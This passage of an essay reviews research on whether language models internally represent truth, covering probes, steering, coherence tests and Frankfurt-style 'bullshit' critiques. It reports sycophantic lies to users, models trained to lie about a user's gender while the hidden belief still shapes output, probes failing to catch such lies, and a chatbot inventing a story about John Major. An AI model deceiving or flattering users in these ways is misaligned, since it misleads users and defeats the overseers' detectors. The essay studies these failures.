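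All four conditions are matters of degree, as they are for people, whose beliefs are not perfectly coherent. Accuracy and use correspond to registering truth and using it. Coherence and uniformity help to show that the state tracks truth rather than something that resembles it. None of the conditions requires the model to care about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs would help a model trying to deceive people as much as one trying to inform them. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) later applied all four conditions to large models, with the clearest results on accuracy and use.

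### Belief judged from the outside

Interpretationism, another tradition in philosophy, ignores the inside of the system. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are among its best-known defenders. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress that on this view beliefs and desires must be attributed together. A man who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. Similarly, a model that says "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital may still count as believing that the answer is Canberra, if its aim is to play a hopeless quiz contestant.

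An interpreter who is free to attribute any desire to a model can make any output fit any belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow very little of this freedom. In one of their three settings, they gave models the records of 500 patients and asked 16 questions about each, including how likely chronic kidney disease was, whether to test for it, and whether to accept a bet at stated odds. If a model acts on a belief, a single number for each patient should predict its answers, and a higher number should always make it more willing to order the test. A single number predicted the most capable models' answers well and weaker models' answers much less well.

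Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models really believe anything. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, chooses the approach most likely to credit models with mental states, but still concludes that they have only a limited range of these states and perform only one type of intentional action.

Interpretationism cannot settle the no-truth claim, because that claim is about an internal state. An enormous table that listed a sensible reply to every possible question could answer as consistently as a believer, even though nothing in it represented truth. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the reverse case, in which a model has internal representations of the world but behaves too erratically to count as having beliefs. However, no real model has room for a table of every possible reply. When a model answers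 thousands of new questions as a consistent believer would, that is indirect evidence that some internal state keeps its answers consistent.

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, urges caution about saying that language models know or believe things. No one is misled when people say that a satnav thinks the car is in a field, but chatbots are so convincing that listeners may take such words literally. Shanahan distinguishes the bare language model from the larger system that developers build around it. He argues that the bare model does not really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level ..." (quoted by Herrmann and Levinstein). In his view, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can check them against the world and revise them. A chatbot that consults reference works comes a little closer to this, and Shanahan does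 not rule out that some future system built on a language model will have beliefs in the full sense.

This is sensible advice about words, and the term "truth representation" follows it by leaving open whether a model has beliefs as people do. But Shanahan also holds that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth. He infers this claim about how the model works from what it does, which is predict text.

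### The argument from the training goal

Van Roy (2023) makes the same inference in *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'*, a short essay written for a discussion of ChatGPT in universities. Like Bender and colleagues, he argues that a language model attaches no meaning to text. He says that people judge whether a statement is true by imagining a model of reality and checking whether the statement holds in it. A language model would have to build such a model during training, and Van Roy says that it cannot. Truth, he writes, "does not magically appear during the training process". He concludes that ChatGPT is inadequate for any task in which truth matters.

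The argument starts from a sound premise, that nothing in the pre-training loss refers to truth. But to conclude that language models do not represent truth, it also needs the premise that a system develops only the abilities its training directly rewards.

Herrmann and Levinstein regard that premise as a philosophical mistake, because a system's goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Natural selection rewards organisms only for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Their paper *Still no lie detector for LLMs* gives the example of an investor who cares only about profit. She still has beliefs about the companies she invests in, because she needs accurate beliefs to make a profit.

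These analogies show that the premise is false in general. Whether it is false for text prediction depends on whether tracking truth makes text easier to predict, which we can check with a small calculation.

### What tracking truth is worth to a predictor

Suppose the training text contains many lines in which a writer labels a claim true or false, such as "Copper conducts electricity: true". Half of the claims are true, and the writers' labels are correct 95% of the time. The model has to predict the label.

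A model that does not track truth can do no better than to give each verdict a probability of one half, since "true" and "false" appear equally often. It pays a penalty of −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, every time. Now take a model that registers whether the claim is true and gives the correct verdict a probability of 95%. It pays only 0.07 bits when the writer is right, and 4.32 bits when the writer is wrong. Its average penalty is:

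−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Tracking truth saves about 0.71 bits per verdict, even though the training program checks only the writers' words. It helps because the writers, or people they learned from, have looked at the world. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such indirect connections to the one between a barometer and a storm. A fall in air pressure causes both the storm and the barometer's reading, so the reading carries information about the storm even though neither causes the other.

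The saving depends on how reliable the writers are.

| Writers' verdicts that are correct | Penalty without tracking truth | Penalty with tracking truth | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 60% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | none |

If the writers are right only half the time, their judgments carry no information about the facts, so tracking truth does not help a model predict what they write. Van Roy's conclusion may be right for subjects where people's claims are little better than guesses.

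Errors that most writers share cause a different problem, because training pushes the model towards them. Suppose that 95% of writers call a popular myth true. A model that based its predictions on the facts, and so gave that verdict a probability of only 5%, would have an average loss of about 4.1 bits. A model that based them on what writers say about the myth would have an average loss of 0.29 bits. Training on prediction therefore rewards tracking what people believe, which matches the truth only as far as people are right. Post-training on human ratings has the same weakness when the raters share the error. Rewards for answers that a computer has checked are different, because they depend on a fact rather than on anyone's opinion.

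A model may also fail to learn to represent truth even if doing so would help it predict text more efficiently. It needs some way to work out which claims are true, and it has none for a stranger's birthday. It might also make the same predictions without representing truth. It could memorise the usual verdict on claims that recur in the training text, or rely on style, since an encyclopedia and an angry forum post differ in tone as well as in accuracy. A truth representation is most useful for a new claim that comes without such clues.

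Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested whether training on prediction alone can produce such a state. They trained very small transformers on artificial texts made of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, on the pattern of "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In some texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A false first half was therefore a warning that the second half would be false too. For a model that knows the correct attributes, the saving from heeding the warning approaches

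H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of true texts and the number of possible attributes is large. The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the main experiment 99% of the texts were true, so tracking truth could improve the model's predictions only slightly. Within about 1,000 batches of training, the model had memorised the correct attributes, and it predicted them with near certainty even after a false first half. After about 7,500 batches, a simple probe abruptly became able to separate true texts from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident of the memorised attribute when the first half was false, which shows that it had begun to use truth in its predictions as well as register it. The model does this by comparing the attribute it has stored for a subject with the attribute in the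 text. When the two match, their contributions largely cancel out, and a later rescaling step turns the small remainder into a more confident prediction. When every training text was true, these models developed no internal state that separated true from false, as the formula would suggest, because the distinction does not improve predictions if no text is false.

The experiment refutes the premise that a predictor develops only what its training directly rewards. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, partly because real falsehoods do not come in perfectly matched pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues did find some clustering in 2,913 news articles, where two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. They present their mechanism as one possible route and do not claim that large models take it. In their artificial texts, "true"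 also means only the attribute that most often follows a subject, so if that attribute had been a common mistake, the model would have treated the mistake as the truth.

There is also evidence against Van Roy's claim that a predictor cannot build a model of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position on the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

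The argument from the training goal justifies some distrust of language models, but it does not establish the no-truth claim. Training a model to predict text does not favor the truth over a falsehood that most writers accept, and it does not give the model anything like a concern for truth. It also does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct, so Van Roy is right that people should check answers that matter. But where writers are usually right, a model predicts better if it represents what is true, and only examining a particular model can show whether it does.

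## Evidence on whether models represent truth

Since 2023, researchers have looked inside dozens of language models for a state that differs between true and false statements. They have usually found one in the more capable models, at least for simple facts. They disagree about how general it is and how much it affects what the models write.

### How a linear probe works

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which a probe takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 activations per token.

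Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, start with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer over the final full stop, where the model's computation can draw on the whole sentence. From each statement's activations, h, they subtract the average over all the training statements, μ. A training program then searches for a list of coefficients, w, one for each activation, that makes this formula give high values for true statements and low values for false ones:

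p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot means multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding the results, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If a model had only two activations, with values of 2 and −1 after the subtraction, and the coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5, the sum would be 2.5 and the probe would give the statement a 92% chance of being true. The researchers fit the coefficients on 70% of the statements and test the probe on the other 30%.

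The coefficients also define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Moving the activations along it raises the probe's output. A simpler way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

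Two tests indicate that what probes pick up comes largely from what the model learned in training. The first tested whether probes could learn to tell true from false using the labels people supply, without any contribution from the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four scored 1.0 with the real weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone reveals which statements are true, using a classifier that saw only the words. The classifier scored close to chance on most of the standard sets of true and false statements.

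### Truth or plausibility

A probe could pass both of these checks and still detect something other than truth. Early work soon ran into this problem. As Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) recount in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on a model's activations for a collection of true and false statements. Burns and colleagues (2023) used no truth labels, but added "True" and "False" to the same text and searched for a direction in the activations along which the two versions behaved like a statement and its negation. Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed Levinstein and Herrmann's test with negated sentences, and the method of Burns and colleagues had similar trouble.

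Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested why probes trained on plain statements can fail on negated ones. Words such as "Beijing" and "China" often occur together. In plain statements about where cities are, the true statements are the ones that pair such words, so a probe can score well by detecting the association. "Beijing is not in China" pairs the same words but is false, and a probe that had learned the association would label it true. Marks and Tegmark's remedy was to train on plain and negated statements together.

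Negated statements provide evidence against the critics' main suspicion, that a model tracks which text is plausible rather than which is true. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. For negated sentences about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", the correlation between truth and the probability that the model gave to the sentence was −0.89, so a probe that read plausibility would get most of them wrong. But a probe trained on plain and negated sentences about cities labelled 96% of them correctly in Llama-2-13B and 99% in Llama-2-70B, according to the figures that *How High Is 0.6?* reproduces. A classifier that saw only the wording labelled 50% correctly.

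Some models fail such tests. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than fifty" and tested it on sentences with "smaller", it was right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% of the time in Llama-2-70B. They infer that larger models develop a more abstract notion of truth. On this test, though, the larger model's probe went only from being mostly wrong to being barely better than guessing.

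Bao and colleagues found a similar trend across eight models from the Llama family. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the post-trained version of that model. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, and this is a lenient standard. Even so, their results suggest that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported were due as much to the weak models of the time as to the probes.

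A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues' city probe was nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked true negations below false ones. By the middle layers it worked on both kinds of statement. The early layers seem to represent something like whether Paris goes with France, and the model processes the "not" only later.

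Bürger and colleagues (2024) handled negation by using two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their classifier was 94% accurate at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions account for about equal shares of the difference between true and false statements at this depth, and that the direction unaffected by "not" accounts for most of it in later layers. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, so their four successes out of six may understate what the model represents in later layers.

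Capable models therefore meet the accuracy condition for simple facts. Their activations separate true sentences from false ones even when the false ones are more plausible as text. The activations of a model that only imitated likely text would not separate them this way.

### One representation or several

Uniformity, the condition that one method of reading a model should work across subjects, has had more mixed results. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, statements that follow by logic, facts within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and descriptions of conduct that people generally regard as ethical. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and they also worked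 well on the other four.

This uniformity is impressive, but the inclusion of fiction makes it harder to interpret. A direction that covers statements about both Frodo and the boiling point of water looks more like "correct according to the relevant source" than "true of the real world". The two coincide for most purposes, but a model that took a conspiracy forum as the relevant source might represent the forum's claims as true.

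The probes then failed on two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a short biography of the user added. The biography might say that the user had a PhD in mathematics and believed the answer was A. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its first answer to the user's, and compared these cases with ones where the model saw the same biography and question but kept its answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could hardly distinguish the two groups, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

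However, a model that changes its answer after reading the biography may not be lying. The biography could have changed its internal estimate of which answer was right, just as a student may sincerely change their mind after hearing a mathematician say "A". If so, a good truth probe should not classify the new answer as false.

To test the other kind of lying, Ying and colleagues put a prompt before each true or false statement telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted the true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score close to 1. The truth probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports similar failures in tests of eight earlier linear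 probes on models playing a character with false beliefs.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it performed about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one subject does not find it. They also found directions that work for only one subject or a few, and they call the range from these to the general direction a "spectrum". But the joint probe has thousands of coefficients and was trained on examples of every kind, so it could be combining several separate signals into one score. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility, which the success of joint training cannot rule out.

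Ying and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth could detect sycophantic lies before and after post-training. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Post-training had moved the internal pattern for sycophantic answers away from the pattern for other falsehoods. They suggest that this shift may help explain why post-trained models flatter users more than base models do. The shift could equally be a result of the flattery, if post-training taught the models to treat agreeing with the user as a different task from reporting facts.

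Truth directions also weaken when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on such lists scored 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. They also tested arithmetic. Activations for true and false equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, were easy to separate in the later layers, but with three operations, as in (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, they were almost completely mixed.

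The models in these tests had between 2 and 9 billion weights and had to work out the answer while reading, without writing down intermediate steps. Most people who glance at the three-step sum have no belief about whether it is correct either. The result suggests that a small model represents whether a statement is true if it can recall or quickly work out the answer, and otherwise does so weakly or not at all.

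Even for simple facts, the truth direction changes with the framing. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the truth direction in the early and middle layers was nearly perpendicular to the one they found for the statement alone.

All these tests use statements that researchers wrote, but people who rely on a chatbot care more about whether the model represents errors in its own answers. Bhandari and colleagues studied this in three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. A probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers may rely on other differences between them, such as wrong answers tending to be longer. To prevent this, the researchers added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Each word followed half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither answer length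 nor the added word by itself helped the probe.

The probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other sets. A score of 0.57 means the probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one only 57 times in 100, where chance would be 50. The models therefore carry a general but faint signal of their own errors. The models are very small, and the researchers needed small neural networks rather than linear probes to get most of these scores.

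So the uniformity condition only partly holds. A probe trained on facts about cities cannot be assumed to work on every other topic, though this does not show that models lack representations of truth.

### Whether models use the state

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation of truth by changing its activations and checking whether its output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a list of statements, each labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", ending with the unlabelled "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and copied activations from that run into the first one, one position at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", although the prompt still said "Chicago". The model was therefore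 using something stored at that point to produce its answer. But the task explicitly asked whether the statement was true, and a model could represent truth for that task without using it when writing an essay.

Ying and colleagues tried a more ordinary task. While Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,024 factual questions, they added a multiple of a truth direction to its activations, a technique called steering. They measured the effect as the change in

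log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one subject raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07. Both effects are small, and steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Ying and colleagues infer that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model but play no causal role in its answers. Another explanation they offer is that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions tested only factual knowledge.

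The general direction's failure to improve answers when steered also leaves open whether the model uses some other direction that carries the same information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three models from different developers, adjusting the strength of each so that all the directions disturbed unrelated text equally. It tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment (whether a review is positive or negative). In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. A probe gains accuracy from anything that correlates with truth, including things that have no effect on the answer.

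Better evidence that models use their representations of truth comes from their confidence in their own answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The models declined mostly on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as much influence on whether they declined as the other factors the researchers tested, such as the question's topic and type.

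Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to test whether confidence caused the choice to answer or decline. They took its average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted the average on 25 where it was not. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect right and wrong answers. The model declined less often when they added this difference to its activations on new questions, and more often when they subtracted it. They had chosen the 50 questions partly by how strongly the model leaned towards declining, so the difference may include a general tendency to decline as well as confidence. Still, changing an internal estimate of whether an answer is right changed the model's behaviour, and such an estimate is close to what the use condition describes.

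Sadeghi and Becker found that steering models towards "unknown" works much less well on errors that the models repeat consistently. They tested three models on trivia questions. Where a model's wrong answers had varied when it was asked several times, steering raised the share of questions it declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points. Where it had given the same wrong answer almost every time, the share rose by only 2 to 5 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the consistent errors are mistaken beliefs, about which the model has no internal doubt to amplify. It is also a problem for users, because the errors that a model repeats with confidence are the hardest to detect from its internal states.

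Models therefore meet the use condition in some tasks, because they use an internal estimate of correctness when they judge a statement or decide whether to answer. The evidence that this estimate also shapes ordinary answers is weaker, and the measured effects there are a few per cent.

### Whether the beliefs fit together

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured coherence in 12 open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. Their probe gives each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. "Neither" covers statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They paired a statement the model appeared to believe, P, with another it did not reject, x, and also probed the sentence "Given x, P". In the logic they use, "Given x, P" counts as true only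 when P is true, so its probability of being true cannot be higher than P's. This is one of four such rules, and at most 0.21% of the pairs in any model and subject obeyed all four.

By this test the models are almost never coherent, but a violation of a tenth of a percentage point counts the same as a contradiction. Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how far each pair was from the nearest coherent set of probabilities:

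d = √( (1/9) × Σ (v − c)² )

v is each of the nine measured probabilities, and c is the matching probability in the nearest coherent set. The typical model's median distance was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the meanings of words. Adjusting the probabilities by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points each would remove the contradictions.

These numbers depend on the probe as well as the model. Errors in the probe may explain some of the incoherence, and its training may explain some of the near-coherence, because the researchers trained it to read "Given x, P" with labels from the same logic they used to test it.

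The study also tested whether a belief's coherence with other beliefs predicts how much it shifts when a user disagrees. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" somewhat plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. Dies and colleagues scored each belief by the share of other accepted or undecided statements that would not overturn it, then had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. Among beliefs that the model held equally strongly, the more fragile ones shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically significant in only 11 of the 36.

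Researchers can also test coherence from a model's behaviour, without a probe. Besides the patient records, Smolin and Wilder used two other sets of 500 cases. In one, the model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the other, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. Each case had 16 questions, of which three were about how likely the event was and 13 called for a decision.

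Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. A doctor who orders a kidney test whenever the chance of disease is above one in three should also accept a bet on the disease that wins two points or loses one. The same doctor should order the test when told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder's single number for the model's belief about a case, z, runs from 0 to 1. They assumed that for each decision j

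logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j above 0

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The values of α and β belong to the question and stay the same for all cases, so only z can differ from one patient to the next. A higher z must always make "yes" more likely.

They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a subject it had not been fitted to. Weaker models often needed stronger evidence when a decision was presented as a bet. This inconsistency had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model from OpenAI.

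This is good evidence that capable models give coherent answers to a single question, even when it is worded in ways that would confuse many people. It isn't evidence that the answers are accurate, because concordance measures how well an observer can predict them. A model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could score as high as one that was right. The models' beliefs also depend on the conversation. When two models reasoned about the same case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their estimates came from which line of reasoning they happened to write.

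Together, the two studies support the view that language models' answers to related questions are approximately coherent. Neither supports the view that those answers share only a style.

### Hidden beliefs and closed models

A model could represent the truth in a form that current probes miss. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, give the best evidence of this in *Did you lie?*. They first told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models could answer correctly. All four lie detectors they tried, including two probes, worked better on more capable models.

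The researchers then trained models to lie and checked what those models believed by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. One model learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny having any information about the user's gender. It answered that it did not know when asked directly, but its hidden belief still affected its output. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form "allée". Yet on models trained in this way, the accuracy of the two probes and a third detector based on the model's output probabilities fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where 50% is chance. A detector that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose beliefs showed up there.

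Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. This includes claims that a model lacks a particular belief, because a probe may fail to detect a belief the model has.

These researchers probed and steered only open-weight models, because outsiders can read a model's activations only if its developer releases the weights. Most of the detailed work used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and even the trillion-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. For closed models, outsiders can study only behaviour, as Smolin and Wilder did with GPT-5.6 Terra. Truth representations in the open-weight models have mostly become clearer as capability has increased, so it would be surprising if the strongest models had none. It is harder to guess how general those representations are, because developers also post-train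 their strongest models heavily, and post-training made sycophantic answers harder for a truth probe to detect in the Llama models.

The claim that language models do not represent truth is false as a general statement. Several open-weight models have internal states that track the truth of simple statements, and in some models such states affect how the model evaluates a claim or whether it answers. The claim may still hold for the weakest models, and for particular questions whose answers a capable model can neither recall nor work out. Critics are also right that no one can yet look inside a model and certify that it represents a given answer as true.

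## Indifference to truth as a different fault from ignorance

Capable models often represent whether a simple statement is true, so ignorance cannot explain all of their false answers. Some critics instead blame indifference to truth, an idea they take from Harry Frankfurt, who used it to distinguish bullshit from lying.

### The liar and the bullshitter

*On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988; first published in 1986) distinguishes bullshit from lying by the speaker's state of mind. A liar intends to deceive people about the facts, or about what he believes the facts to be. A bullshitter may intend neither, and what he says may be true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter must try to deceive us about "his enterprise". His listeners think he is telling them how things are, when he is doing something else.

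One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who speaks grandly about God and country. He may know little about religion or American history. He wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and what he says serves that purpose equally well whether it is true or false.

Fisher (2024) lists four conditions in Frankfurt's account of bullshit. The speaker does not care whether the statement is true, does not care what the audience believes, and wants the audience to think he is not bullshitting. The fourth condition is that bullshitting and lying are mutually exclusive. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to all four.

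Frankfurt called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". According to the magazine Prospect's account of his reasoning, the difference between true and false matters as much to a liar as to an honest person, while a bullshitter ignores it. An engineer who wants to hide that a bridge is unsafe, for example, must first form an opinion about whether it is safe and then lead people to believe the opposite. Frankfurt later added that civilised life needs institutions that depend on people respecting the difference between true and false, and that this respect weakens when bullshit is common and people treat it as harmless.

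This argument is about habits and norms, so it does not show that a typical piece of bullshit does more damage than a typical lie. The engineer's lie could kill people, while the orator's guesses about the Founding Fathers may hurt no one. Whether exposure to bullshit weakens people's respect for truth is also a factual question that a philosophical essay cannot settle.

On Frankfurt's account, a bullshitter can be intelligent. He counted advertising among the clearest cases of bullshit, and advertising agencies employ clever people. Critics who accuse language models of bullshit can therefore avoid Aaronson's charge that they consider the models both worthless and dangerous. A fluent speaker who does not care about truth can do more harm than a clumsy one, because more people will listen. But accusing models of bullshit is different from claiming that they do not represent truth, since a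 bullshitter may know what is true.

### The accusation against ChatGPT

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published the best-known version of the accusation that language models are indifferent to truth in 2024. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model has misperceived something and that connecting it to real sources would fix the problem. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they ask general readers to call the errors "bullshit" instead.

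They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and divide it into two kinds. *Hard bullshit* is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as with the orator, while *soft bullshit* is produced without that intention. One of Frankfurt's own examples seems to be soft. When Fania Pascal was ill, she told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Her disregard for accuracy annoyed him, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about how much she knew about injured dogs.

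Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, which they count as indifference to truth. If it has intentions, they reflect its developers' goal of producing text that passes for human writing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that likely sentences are often true, so ChatGPT will be right more often than chance. They still count its correct answers as bullshit, since human bullshitters also include some truth in order to be convincing.

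"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and on some philosophical views such a function amounts to something like an intention. If so, ChatGPT intends to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation, which misleads people in this way. The paper also discusses a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT. The student does not care whether the essay is accurate and wants the teacher to believe that an attentive person wrote it, so the student is bullshitting even if ChatGPT has no intentions.

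The first half of the main argument proves very little. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge that a rock does not intend to convey truths either. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. This makes its lack of concern for truth matter more, but every program lacks this concern, so it cannot explain why a model answers one question correctly and another incorrectly.

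The second half infers the system's goal from next-word prediction. But developers also reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and a model trained this way produces answers that depend on what is correct, even if it cares about nothing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater add that developers did not design these models to represent the world. This is close to the no-truth claim and has the same weakness as Van Roy's argument, because a model's design does not determine what it represents after training.

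### Whether a program can be indifferent

Several philosophers have replied that the accusation does not fit a program. *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (Tigard, 2025) argues that the critics judge too quickly. The output may resemble bullshit, but Frankfurt's bullshitter has aims, and Tigard thinks a language model has none. Fisher raises the related problem that someone can be indifferent to the truth of what they say only if they say something. The wind says nothing when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, and neither do pebbles that happen to spell "hi".

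Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a chatbot's answer is strictly neither true nor false, and it would be a mistake to call it bullshit or a lie.

This objection may be correct about the word, but it makes little difference to the people who use the answers. Whatever philosophers conclude about the meaning of a chatbot's reply, a customer who asks whether a microwave has a child lock reads the reply as ordinary English and relies on it to decide what to buy. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, the customer can end up with the wrong microwave.

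Fisher therefore considers how an answer is produced instead of the speaker's attitude. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this but don't have to. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced a story about a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, in which Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same question by saying that no record of the incident existed. Fisher notes that other users could still obtain false accounts, so she offers the change only as an example of what is possible.

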